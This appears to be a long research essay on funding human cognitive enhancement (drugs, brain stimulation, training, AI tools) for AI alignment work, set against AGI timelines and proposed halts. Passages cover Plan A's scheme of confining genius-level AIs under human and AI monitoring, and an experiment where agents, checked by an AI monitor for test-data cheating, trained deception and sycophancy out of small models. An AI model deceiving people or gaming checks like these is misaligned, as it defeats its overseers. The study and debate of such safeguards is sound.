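If the chance of AGI is 5% a year, the risk of catastrophe falls by 12.9% minus 7.7%, or about 5 percentage points. At 10% a year, which makes AGI more likely than not within seven years, the reduction is still about 1 point. Under Ord's forecast, it is roughly 4 points. Even a 1-point reduction matters a great deal, because the catastrophe might be human extinction.

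The calculation favors enhancement by assuming that AGI always ends in catastrophe if it arrives before the enhanced researchers have done their work, and that their work always succeeds. If they had a one in five chance of success, the gains would shrink to about 1 point and 0.2 points. Ten years is also a lot for a small funder to save. Bringing the solution forward by one year, from year 40 to year 39, is worth about 0.7 points at the lower rate and 0.16 at the higher one, before any discount for failure. The allocation will also depend on how many years a given sum could save.

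Benson-Tilsen also suggests that a credible plan for making people smarter would weaken companies' excuse for building AGI, which is the abundance it would bring. If so, enhancement could help before any enhanced child grew up. Benson-Tilsen expects this effect to be small, because many people in the industry want money or status and would find another justification.

Ord accepts that there are reasons to give early deadlines more than their share of effort, since work aimed at them is more concrete and more neglected, and society is least prepared in those futures. But Ord would rather have different people specialise in different dates than have everyone choose projects that pay off in a year or two. In an earlier post, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen also wanted people to prepare for AGI in 20 or 50 years as well as in the next 10. On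 this view, a funder should consider what other funders already cover as well as the forecasts. Later dates are probably less well covered, since so few people work on enhancement.

### How a halt changes the order of events

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect enhancement to beat today's AI companies to superintelligence. On If Anyone Builds It, they write that enhancement is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, or whenever the next basic breakthrough comes. They also say it can't run alongside an AI race, because even if new medical technology lifted people well past Einstein's level, those people probably couldn't design a safe superintelligence under that pressure. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to first shut down the development of more powerful AI and then give a large number of enhanced researchers years or decades to work.

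As a hypothetical example, suppose the deadline would be 2032 without a halt, and governments impose one at the start of 2028, with four years of AI progress still to go. An 18-year halt would end in 2046 and move the deadline to 2050, just as the first enhanced researchers started work. Each further year of halt would give them a year of research, so giving them 20 years would take a 38-year halt, lasting until 2066.

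Even a small chance of such a halt can make a slow method much more likely to be ready in time. If the yearly chance of AGI is 10%, a method that starts to produce results in 2050 has only an 8% chance of doing so before AGI arrives. If there is also a one in ten chance that a halt begins very soon and lasts until the method is ready, the figure rises to about 17%. A funder who is pessimistic about how much time there is may therefore care more about the odds of a halt than about any forecast of AI progress.

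But a halt would help the unaided team too. Thirty-eight more years would give its 20 members and their replacements 760 researcher-years. Muehlhauser's estimate of 50 to 150 years for very able but ordinary people would start to look less hopeless. A halt therefore favours enhancement over ordinary research only to the extent that the threshold view is right and those 760 years would go into ideas that don't work.

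Benson-Tilsen replies that a halt only postpones the danger unless there is progress towards a lasting solution in the meantime. If enhancement is the only lasting solution in sight, having it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the halt by a year. The work should therefore start before the halt does, because a funder who waits for governments to act delays enhancement by the length of the wait.

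Yudkowsky and Soares call enhancement the most promising of many things humanity could try after a shutdown, but they say it is very uncertain whether it would work. They also want to cooperate on a halt with people who dislike enhancement altogether.

### How a halt could backfire

Stopping the visible companies could let somebody worse take the lead. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a critique of the shutdown that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, warns that an underground lab might win during the ban. One commenter replies that secret projects are easier now, when there are hardly any controls. A good ban would reduce the number of secret projects by leaving them short of chips and staff, although a bad one might improve the chances of any that remained.

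How much time a halt would buy depends largely on how hard superintelligence is to build. If it takes a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, inspectors can find it. If a small group could build it with ordinary hardware and a clever algorithm, a ban would remove the cautious developers and leave the secretive ones. According to the critique, superintelligence is relatively easy to build, while the commenter expects it to need large resources in the near term. The recent advances came from very large companies, which supports the commenter's view for now, but better algorithms steadily reduce the hardware needed.

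The period before a ban took effect could be dangerous, because companies might race to finish their systems before the deadline. The commenter agrees that some would act recklessly sooner, but thinks this is better than acting recklessly later, when their systems would be more powerful. Other companies might become more careful in order to persuade governments that a ban was unnecessary. Nobody has good evidence on which reaction would be stronger.

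A halt might also slow safety research, because the plan bans publishing AI research, and work that explains how a network functions can also help people build a more powerful one. The commenter replies that physicists and mathematicians have long done serious classified work, and expects the secrecy to cover mainly the design of AI systems, their algorithms and their hardware. No one in the exchange mentions that secrecy would also reduce the number of people who could check a proposed safety solution, though Dai wanted thousands.

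The halt would slow some kinds of safety research more than others. A team that studies each new generation of models would have no new models to study, although it could learn more about the old ones. Theorists would lose much less, and theory is the work Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced researchers to do.

Finally, a halt might gain less time than its length suggests, because progress could be faster once it ended. Ord told Wiblin that computing power could accumulate during a moratorium while many countries and companies reached a level just below the forbidden one, ready to race when the moratorium ended. In the invented example, a large stock of new chips might compress the last four years of progress into a few weeks. The halt would then have to last about four years longer to give the enhanced researchers the same time. Ord suggested that governments could respond by restricting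 the few companies that make the essential chipmaking equipment. A long moratorium might also become easier to maintain as people got used to it and investors stopped betting on its end.

### Plan A and its dry tinder

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States makes only good decisions while other countries behave realistically. In Plan A, AI development slows down, with a pause during the slowdown. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, summarises the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

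1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips, track down about 98.5% of those that exist, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect.
2. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger AI under a limit that both countries raise together.
3. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the greatest human geniuses.
4. They confine these AIs to guarded data centres, where people and other AIs watch them, and put them to work on alignment.
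5. Once everyone is very certain that the AIs are safe, perhaps around 2040, governments give them control over the most dangerous decisions, such as the use of nuclear weapons. Superintelligence comes later.

The planners fear going too slowly as well as too fast. Alexander notes that the main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that hid the missing 1.5% of chips might use them to set off runaway improvement in AI after a little more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment too small to find. The planners therefore want to get what they need from the agreement within a decade or two, about half the 38 years in the example above.

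Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that the plan restrains software while computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. The 100-fold increase by 2033 would therefore make it about 25 times as fast (5 × 5), and the total 10,000-fold increase by 2040 would make it about 600 times as fast. If the agreement broke down in 2040, an explosion that would have taken a year could take about a day.

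As a safeguard, Plan A has each country put its data centres where the other can destroy them, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought doubts that either country would actually destroy them. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between destroying both countries' data centres and joining the race. If it chose to destroy them, it would also need to destroy the chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. The fear of retaliation that deters countries from nuclear attack would here deter them from punishing cheating.

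Forethought leans towards the reverse order, banning new chip factories and data centres first while letting software improve slowly. Governments could easily allow more hardware later, but would be reluctant to destroy what they had already built. However, software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware, and very large models whose reasoning people can read are probably safer than smaller ones whose reasoning they can't. Forethought is unsure which version is safer and remains sympathetic to Plan A overall. A faster intelligence explosion makes little difference to someone who thinks disaster is 99% likely anyway, but for someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects no explosion without the plan, the stored computing power could make matters much worse.

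Plan A, as Alexander describes it, doesn't include enhancement, and Forethought's reply doesn't mention it. The plan deals with the shortage of geniuses by running AIs, which could put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. Enhanced children who started work around 2050 would be ten years too late for the main decisions. A halt long enough to wait for them would also need Forethought's restrictions on hardware. If computing power kept growing at Plan A's rate for the late 2030s, another ten years would make a possible intelligence explosion a further 25 times faster.

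Yudkowsky and Soares reject handing alignment to AI. They think an AI that can solve problems the best humans can't is clever enough to be dangerous, and that people have no way to check whether its proposals are safe. Plan A relies on confining the AIs to deal with the danger, and on rival AIs to do much of the checking. People would still have to decide when to trust the result, and they would have many more plausible proposals to judge than any team does now. Faster forms of enhancement might help with this if they improved judgement and not just output.

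### Where governments stand

No halt was in force in late 2026. In the United States, officials were still arguing about a much milder measure, requirements for independent audits. Mother Jones describes these requirements slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and disputes in Congress. Meanwhile, the companies decided what access outside inspectors like METR would get. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and much of that plan remained to be done.

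A funder shouldn't assume present policy will last. Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because more capable systems would make the danger visible to both. He says people who call such an agreement impossible to verify have often thought about it for less than a day. During the Cold War, the two sides needed to prove they had given up nuclear bombers, and somebody eventually suggested sawing the planes in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them.

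Ord also expects moral norms to contribute to a halt, but his example is awkward for anyone who wants a halt followed by enhancement. Around 1900, many intellectuals assumed that people would engineer better humans as soon as they knew how. People now largely have the ability, but hardly anyone uses it, because most people came to think it wrong. Reprogenetics would need that norm to weaken during the same years that a halt would need a similar norm against superintelligence to take hold.

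## Drugs, brain stimulation and training for working researchers

A team can try drugs, electrical brain stimulation or training on its current members within months. A funder needs to know whether these methods help healthy, very able adults solve hard problems. A drug that only keeps a tired person awake can seem to do so, as can a treatment that corrects a deficit or an exercise that raises the score on one test.

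The gain needed to break even depends on how much money and time the enhancement takes. The figure of 11% applies only if the whole tenth goes into enhancement. Pills cost much less than that and take no working time, so a gain of 1 or 2% might cover their cost. An exercise that takes 40 minutes of an eight-hour day uses 8% of a researcher's time, so output in the remaining hours has to rise by 9% for the team to break even.

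### Stimulants

Most of the evidence concerns three prescription drugs. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (often sold as Ritalin) and amphetamines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep in the daytime. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies that compared a single dose with a placebo in healthy adults who were not short of sleep. Overall, modafinil improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate by 0.21.

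If intelligence itself rose by that much, the gain would be 2 or 3 IQ points. But the participants did short laboratory tests of memory, attention and self-control. Methylphenidate helped mainly with recall (0.43 SD) and sustained attention (0.42), and modafinil's only clear benefit was in updating information held in memory (0.28). The true effects may be smaller, because Roberts and colleagues could not get usable data from 22 more papers, many of which reported no effect.

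They found no reliable benefit from d-amphetamine and thought researchers could probably drop it, which goes a little too far. Their best estimate for it was also 0.21 SD, but the results varied so widely that the true effect could be anything from slightly harmful to nearly half an SD.

*Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (Repantis, Bovy and colleagues, 2020) tested logical reasoning, among other abilities, in 48 men. Each man took a placebo on one day and a drug on another, with 16 men each assigned to methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine. None of the drugs significantly improved reasoning, but a trial with groups of 16 can easily miss a small benefit. The share of correct reasoning answers rose from 68% to 74% on methylphenidate, though scores varied so much between men that chance could explain the rise. Men who had learned 72 words on methylphenidate remembered about 21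 of them a day later, against 14 on the placebo, and caffeine sped up reactions.

*Objective and Subjective Cognitive Enhancing Effects of Mixed Amphetamine Salts* (Ilieva, Boland and Farah, 2012) reports a trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, in 46 healthy young adults. The trial used 13 measures, including intelligence and creativity, and was designed to detect gains of half a standard deviation or more. Overall, participants did not improve on any measure. On three tasks, including a standard test of abstract reasoning, there were signs that people of lower ability did better on the drug, but a safety team has few such people.

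### Chess and knapsacks

Two trials used tasks more like research. Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues (2017), in *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, gave 39 male players each of the three drugs and a placebo on different days. Under each condition, the players played twenty 15-minute games against a computer program set to their strength. All three drugs made them think for longer, and they lost more games on time. Across all 3,059 games, the drugs made no difference to the results. When the researchers left out the games lost on time, players scored higher on modafinil and methylphenidate than on the placebo.

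Klaus Lieb, who led the trial, compared the gain to having the white pieces in every game, which gives about a 5% better chance of winning. His team also stressed in ECNP's press release, *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), that the trial was fairly small and needed to be repeated by others. Leaving out 183 games removes the drugs' main drawback from the comparison. It may also overstate their benefit, because players often run short of time in difficult positions, which would leave the easier games in the analysis. But researchers don't have a chess clock, and slower, more careful thought might well be useful to them.

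The second trial gives less reason to expect that. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 adults a puzzle called the knapsack problem. Each person saw 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and had to pick the most valuable set that stayed under a weight limit. Taking the items with the most value for their weight often fails, so a systematic search works better. Everyone did eight puzzles, twice each, on four days at least a week apart, after taking a placebo or a dose of methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine or modafinil at the high end of the ordinary range.

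People found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. The average value of their answers fell slightly with the drugs. People on methylphenidate spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones without it, but the extra time did not improve their results. On every drug, each move added less value, apparently because people began from a more random selection.

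People who made the most productive moves on the placebo tended to fall below average on each of the drugs, while weak performers tended to rise above it. This would worry a team of strong performers, but it is hard to interpret. People who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, and it isn't clear why, since the two drugs act on the brain in similar ways.

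Both trials found that stimulants make people work longer at a problem. Chess players have years of practice in choosing moves, so the extra time goes into a method that already works. The knapsack volunteers had to come up with a method, and their extra effort was mostly wasted. Running a planned set of experiments is probably more like the chess, and looking for a new idea in alignment more like the knapsack problem. Both trials used single doses, so they don't show the effects of taking the drug every working day for a year.

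### Who gains from a stimulant

A brain-scan study suggests why able people gain so little from stimulants. In *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025) analysed scans of 5,795 American children, 337 of whom had taken a stimulant that morning. Stimulant use was associated with differences in regions linked to wakefulness and reward, and the pattern closely resembled that of children who slept longer. The researchers found no significant difference in the networks that direct attention.

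The children's grades and test scores were consistent with this. Among children with ADHD, those on a stimulant did better than those without one. Among children who slept too little, those on a stimulant got better grades, about as good as those of well-rested children. Children with neither problem had no better grades or test scores with a stimulant, though they reacted about a tenth of a second faster. The study did not randomly assign stimulants, so other differences between the families could have contributed to these results. The adult part of the study scanned five people to test whether the brain changes were the same, and did not test whether their thinking improved.

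A team probably has some members who sleep too little and perhaps one or two with undiagnosed ADHD. A stimulant, or simply more sleep, could make a real difference for them, and a doctor's appointment is a cheap way to find out. *Doping in chess*, a German review, reports that all these drugs work better on tired people and that higher doses of caffeine have effects of similar size. A tired researcher might therefore start with sleep and coffee. Methylphenidate and amphetamine are controlled drugs that can be abused, and using them heavily to cover up lost sleep would not undo the harm from losing it.

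### Electrical stimulation

Stimulation devices pass a weak current through electrodes on the scalp to make the brain area underneath more active. The most common kind uses a steady direct current. *Meta-modeling the effects of anodal left prefrontal transcranial direct current stimulation* covers studies of how single sessions affect healthy volunteers' working memory, which is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. It reports that stimulation explained only 2.5 to 4% of the variance and was no more effective than memory training.

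A newer experiment applied a randomly fluctuating current while people were learning. Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation*, split 72 young adults into three groups. One received the current over the front of the brain, another received it over an area further back, and the third received a sham current. All three groups spent half an hour a day for five days learning to solve unfamiliar arithmetic problems, some by applying a procedure and others by memorising the answers.

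The group stimulated at the front of the brain became faster at the problems that needed the procedure. The researchers estimated that this group answered about half a second sooner than the sham group, on problems that took roughly three seconds at first. The group stimulated further back showed no reliable gain. The people who benefited were mainly those with weaker connections between the front and back areas, who would usually have learned less well. People who are already good at mathematics may have little to gain, though a researcher learning an unfamiliar technique might benefit.

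Stimulation that improves one ability can also impair another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh in which stimulating one brain area helped people learn new number symbols faster but left them less able to use the symbols automatically. Stimulating a different area had the opposite effects. A trial that measured only learning speed would miss this loss.

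### Working-memory training

Intelligence correlates with working memory, so people have long hoped that training working memory would raise intelligence. The best-known exercise is dual n-back. Squares light up on a grid while a voice reads out letters, and the player presses a key whenever the square or the letter matches the one from, say, three steps earlier. The number of steps increases as the player improves.

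*Intelligence Amplification Map* (Anders, 2021) presents a brief survey from 2011 of 46 ways to raise intelligence, in the hope that smarter researchers would find still better ways. The survey left open whether dual n-back worked, partly because early experimenters had used unusual time limits on their intelligence tests. The only methods that seemed likely to have notable effects were memory techniques, such as picturing items to remember along an imagined route. These techniques help people remember lists, but they don't help them find flaws in an argument.

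Later reviews of n-back training were mostly unfavourable. In 2015 Jacky Au and colleagues pooled 20 studies and did find a gain of about 0.24 SD on tests of reasoning, or 3 to 4 IQ points. But a year later Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme pooled 87 publications on working-memory training in general and found less benefit. People improved at tasks similar to the ones they had practised, but showed no convincing gain in reasoning, reading or arithmetic over people who had spent the same time on another activity. That comparison matters because people who know they are getting special training try harder and expect to do well. Half an hour of training a day would take about 6% of a researcher's working time and, on this evidence, mainly improve their scores on dual n-back and similar tasks.

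### Training in reasoning

If the field lacks judgement, training it directly makes more sense. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit founded in Berkeley in 2012, tried to do this in workshops of about four days. It taught techniques such as imagining that a plan has already failed to see why, and tracing a disagreement to a belief that would change either person's mind if they revised it. From late 2016 it openly directed this work at AI risk, hoping that people who reasoned better would be more likely to notice the problem and work on it sensibly.

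CFAR surveyed participants before a workshop and again about a year later. They reported modest improvements, such as in life satisfaction and emotional stability. But people mostly rated themselves, and there was no control group, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the workshop rather than from whatever else motivated people do in a year. More importantly for a safety team, becoming happier or more emotionally stable doesn't necessarily make someone right more often. CFAR ran far fewer workshops after 2020 and announced new ones in 2025. Some of its alumni work in AI safety, but many were interested in it before they attended, and nobody knows how many would have entered the field anyway.

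Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong, proposed in 2023 to build training around quick feedback. People work on difficult puzzles with known answers, such as tricky physics questions, until they are 95% sure. They then check whether they are right about 95% of the time and work out what would have got them to the answer sooner. This exercises the skill that Yudkowsky and Soares care about, knowing when one has found the answer. It is unclear whether that skill carries over from physics puzzles to research questions with no known answer, and dual n-back failed because its benefits did not carry over to other tasks.

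The best evidence that training can improve judgement comes from forecasting tournaments run between 2011 and 2015. Psychologists randomly assigned some forecasters to less than an hour of training in probability. Over the following year, those forecasters were 6 to 11% more accurate on geopolitical questions than those without the training. An hour is about 0.05% of a working year, so even a much smaller gain would justify the time. However, geopolitical questions have answers within months, unlike most questions about superintelligence.

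### Whether weak methods are worth funding

None of these methods comes near 1 SD, so all are weak by Benson-Tilsen's cut-offs. Benson-Tilsen would rather fund strong methods, for two main reasons. The first is that intelligence has increasing returns, so going from an IQ of 130 to 160 adds far more to what a person can contribute than going from 100 to 130. Benson-Tilsen admits that this needs a citation, though the Olympiad results lend it some support. The second is that weak methods aren't much easier to find. The hard part is learning which changes in a brain raise general intelligence at all, and anyone who knows that could probably get a much larger gain from the same method.

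Several practical objections follow.

- Weak methods seldom stack. Coffee and a good night's sleep add up to some extent, but a second stimulant on top of the first soon does harm. Methods that act in quite different ways might combine better, and then somebody has to develop several of them.
- Small effects are hard to measure. They vary between people and may take months to appear, and enthusiasts who test themselves have produced many false alarms.
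- Weak methods spread slowly. Sleep is free and it works, yet a quarter or more of American adults sleep badly.
- Most of them lead nowhere stronger. If more blood flow to the brain helped a little, much more blood flow probably wouldn't help a lot.

Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that the notion of a weak method is muddled, that some of the arguments may be circular, and that one cheap new method that clearly worked would nearly refute the case against weak methods. The circularity is a real weakness, because if every weak method with good evidence behind it counts as an early form of a strong one, weak methods look hopeless by definition. Benson-Tilsen also suspects that some moderately easy gains remain. General intelligence may depend on many parts of the brain, each of which needs a slight adjustment, and a determined, well-documented search, which nobody seems to have made, could find several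 small gains that add up.

The dispute is partly about goals. Benson-Tilsen wants geniuses, while a funder who doubts the threshold view only needs the benefit to exceed the cost. An hour of forecasting training can meet that standard even if it leads to no further gains.

### What half a standard deviation would do

Weak methods look best when a great many people use them. Benson-Tilsen imagines one that adds 0.5 SD, or 7.5 IQ points, and that a random 10% of people take up. Anyone who was already at 152.5 or above would then be at 160 or above. About 1 person in 4,300 is at 152.5 or higher, compared with 1 in 32,000 at 160 or higher, so among the users such people become about 7.3 times as common. Nothing changes for the other 90%. Over the whole population the factor is

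0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7.3 ≈ 1.6

The same sum for a strong method that only 1% of people use comes out very differently.

| | Weak method | Strong method |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per user | 0.5 SD | 3 SD |
| Share of people who use it | 10% | 1% |
| IQs of 160 and above, among users | 7 times as common | 5,000 times as common |
| IQs of 160 and above, in the whole population | 1.6 times as common | about 50 times as common |
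| Users needed for one more person at that level | about 5,000 | about 6 |

In a country of 100 million people, the weak method would produce about 2,000 more people with IQs of 160 or above, some of whom might work on alignment. Benson-Tilsen therefore thinks spreading a working weak method would be valuable, and possibly the top priority if doing so were far easier than inventing a strong one. No current method delivers an average gain of 0.5 SD, although embryo selection comes close.

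A team of 20 can't benefit in this way, because it is far too small to have people just below every threshold. The team would instead get the average gain. If half an SD of intelligence were worth as much as half an SD of Olympiad score was in Agarwal and Gaule's data, each researcher would publish about 15% more. That would be well worth paying for, but it assumes that a drug can have the same effect as a lifelong difference in ability, and drug trials found much smaller effects on much narrower skills.

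### Running a fair trial on a team

A small team should leave prescription drugs to doctors and to trials with ethical approval, because employees may find it hard to refuse a pill their manager is enthusiastic about. Taking part in any trial should be voluntary. Caffeine, sleep schedules and training are easier to test.

1. Before starting, the team writes down what it will test, one main measure, the smallest gain that would justify carrying on, and which results it will leave out.
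2. Somebody outside the team prepares tasks close to the real work, such as unfamiliar arguments, some sound and some with a planted flaw. Each session uses new ones, in random order, so that practice doesn't pass for enhancement.
3. The outsider hands out identical capsules, active or placebo, in an order that chance decides. Training has no placebo, so half the team takes the course first while the other half spends the same hours on something else useful.
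4. People who don't know who took what mark the answers. They count sound arguments that someone rejected as well as flaws that someone missed.
5. After each session, participants guess which capsule they had and rate their own performance.

Testing caffeine takes extra care because regular coffee drinkers may get withdrawal headaches on placebo days, which makes the caffeine days look better by comparison. Participants would have to give up coffee for a week or two beforehand, and the team may find this the hardest part of the trial.

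The main obstacle is the size of the team. If 20 people each did one session on the capsule and one on the placebo, and their scores were about as consistent between sessions as Roberts and colleagues assumed, a trial would reliably detect only a gain of about half an SD or more. To detect 0.2 SD, everyone would need about six sessions of each. At two hours a session, that is 480 hours, or three months of one person's work. This may be reasonable for something the team would use for years, but if several teams pooled their results, each would need to spend less time.

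People's own impressions are a poor substitute for measured performance. In the Adderall trial, participants believed the drug had helped them more than the placebo had, even though most of their scores were no better. *Perceived cognitive performance in off‐prescription users of modafinil and methylphenidate*, an online survey, found that people who took these drugs without a prescription reported far fewer everyday mental slips than non-users, but more procrastination. If a team's members feel sharper on the capsule but find no more flaws, the capsule is improving their mood. If they can tell which capsule they took, expectation may explain even a real difference in scores.

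Testing many things at once can also mislead. Repantis and colleagues ran 45 statistical tests, and at the usual threshold about two would look like successes even if no drug had any effect. Eight of the results for methylphenidate passed that threshold, but only two survived a correction for the number of tests: less fatigue and better recall of words after a day. A team that uses a dozen measures without such a correction can easily mistake chance for a benefit.

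More output is also a doubtful sign of improvement, as the knapsack players' extra moves showed. A team on a stimulant might write more drafts and run more experiments but accept as many bad ideas as before, or more. If the trial looks successful only after someone excludes the bad weeks, the team should write that exclusion into the plan and run the whole trial again.

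## AI tools as help for human researchers

AI tools are the closest alternative to biological enhancement. Existing researchers can use them immediately, and a funder would pay for them out of the same tenth. The reported gains are also much larger than those from stimulants. Technical workers typically say that AI makes their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

But the unaided team already has commercial AI and gets that gain too. The funder is deciding whether to pay for a bigger allowance for AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves), more computing power for experiments, or training in how to use both.

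### From a slowdown to a speed-up

Between February and June 2025, METR ran the best-known trial of AI tools. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks, most of them an hour or two long, on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

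The slowdown finding is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, since many later figures rely on self-reports.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the newcomers 4% less, though both results were consistent with no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated an overall speed-up of 6%. The estimated speed-up was 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to help substantially, and 25% for the programmer who gained most.

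METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, which would have shown a large gain. Programmers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

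Surveys avoid this problem but have the earlier one with self-reports. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, how much AI helped them. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week works much faster, but adds little value if the project didn't need the chart.

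Even the lower range may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who know how far off such guesses can be, reported the smallest gains. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two measures. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. Respondents also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when it was slowing down the programmers in METR's trial. The two groups were different people doing different work, but a cautious funder should probably assume a gain of about 1.4 times.

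### Estimates from inside the AI companies

Staff at the leading AI companies use the strongest models and face fewer usage limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate. Its main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause this acceleration.

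Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those with the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called this very weak evidence, because people had answered informal polls with little thought and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing.

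The AI Futures Project's forecast in November used METR's estimate for the whole company. Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up from AI alone at 1.7, which matches crediting AI with 80% of a doubling if the causes multiply each other (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). They stress that this is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive.

The difference arises because research also needs experiments, which require chips that AI assistance doesn't supply. Suppose, for illustration, that with computing power fixed, the pace of research grows with the square root of the work the staff get done. To make research 1.7 times as fast, the staff would have to get 1.7² ≈ 2.9 times as much work done. By the same rule, tools that doubled the work a safety team got done would speed up its research by only about 40%.

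Several details make the estimate for Anthropic less certain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Most tasks in the index are also easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

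OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The share also varied a great deal with the kind of work.

| Work OpenAI's researchers gave to agents | Estimated share the agents finished on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
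| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train or evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

The 29% figure is discouraging for safety teams because building evaluations is a large part of many teams' work. Naam found that the length of task agents can finish 80% of the time is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. On much longer tasks, a person has to check the work or expect frequent failures.

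The company also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents produces as much as the whole team would without them, the agents multiply each person's output by 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7. This estimate is within the range in METR's survey, but like that survey, it relies on people's opinions about a situation they didn't experience.

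*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same figures, says that OpenAI's safety researchers credited humans with all the main ideas behind their work on the company's two latest flagship models. One researcher in another area, however, said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another researcher thought people were still better at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

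### Experiments in which AI did the safety research

In an earlier Anthropic experiment, agents outperformed two human researchers on a single problem with a single score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

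1. Four agents surveyed the published research on one kind of misbehaviour.
2. Five other agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a way to train it out of a small model and wrote up the method before seeing any results.
3. An AI monitor read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. A method failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
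5. The agents read each other's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

For each of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because their score was the best of about 150 attempts, while the humans couldn't see their results and improve their ideas. In a fairer comparison, 30 runs that started from a human's idea did no better or worse than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

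The agents were also cheap. Each cost about $4 an hour in AI usage, so running five agents for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips. One human idea cost up to $1,200, at $150 an hour.

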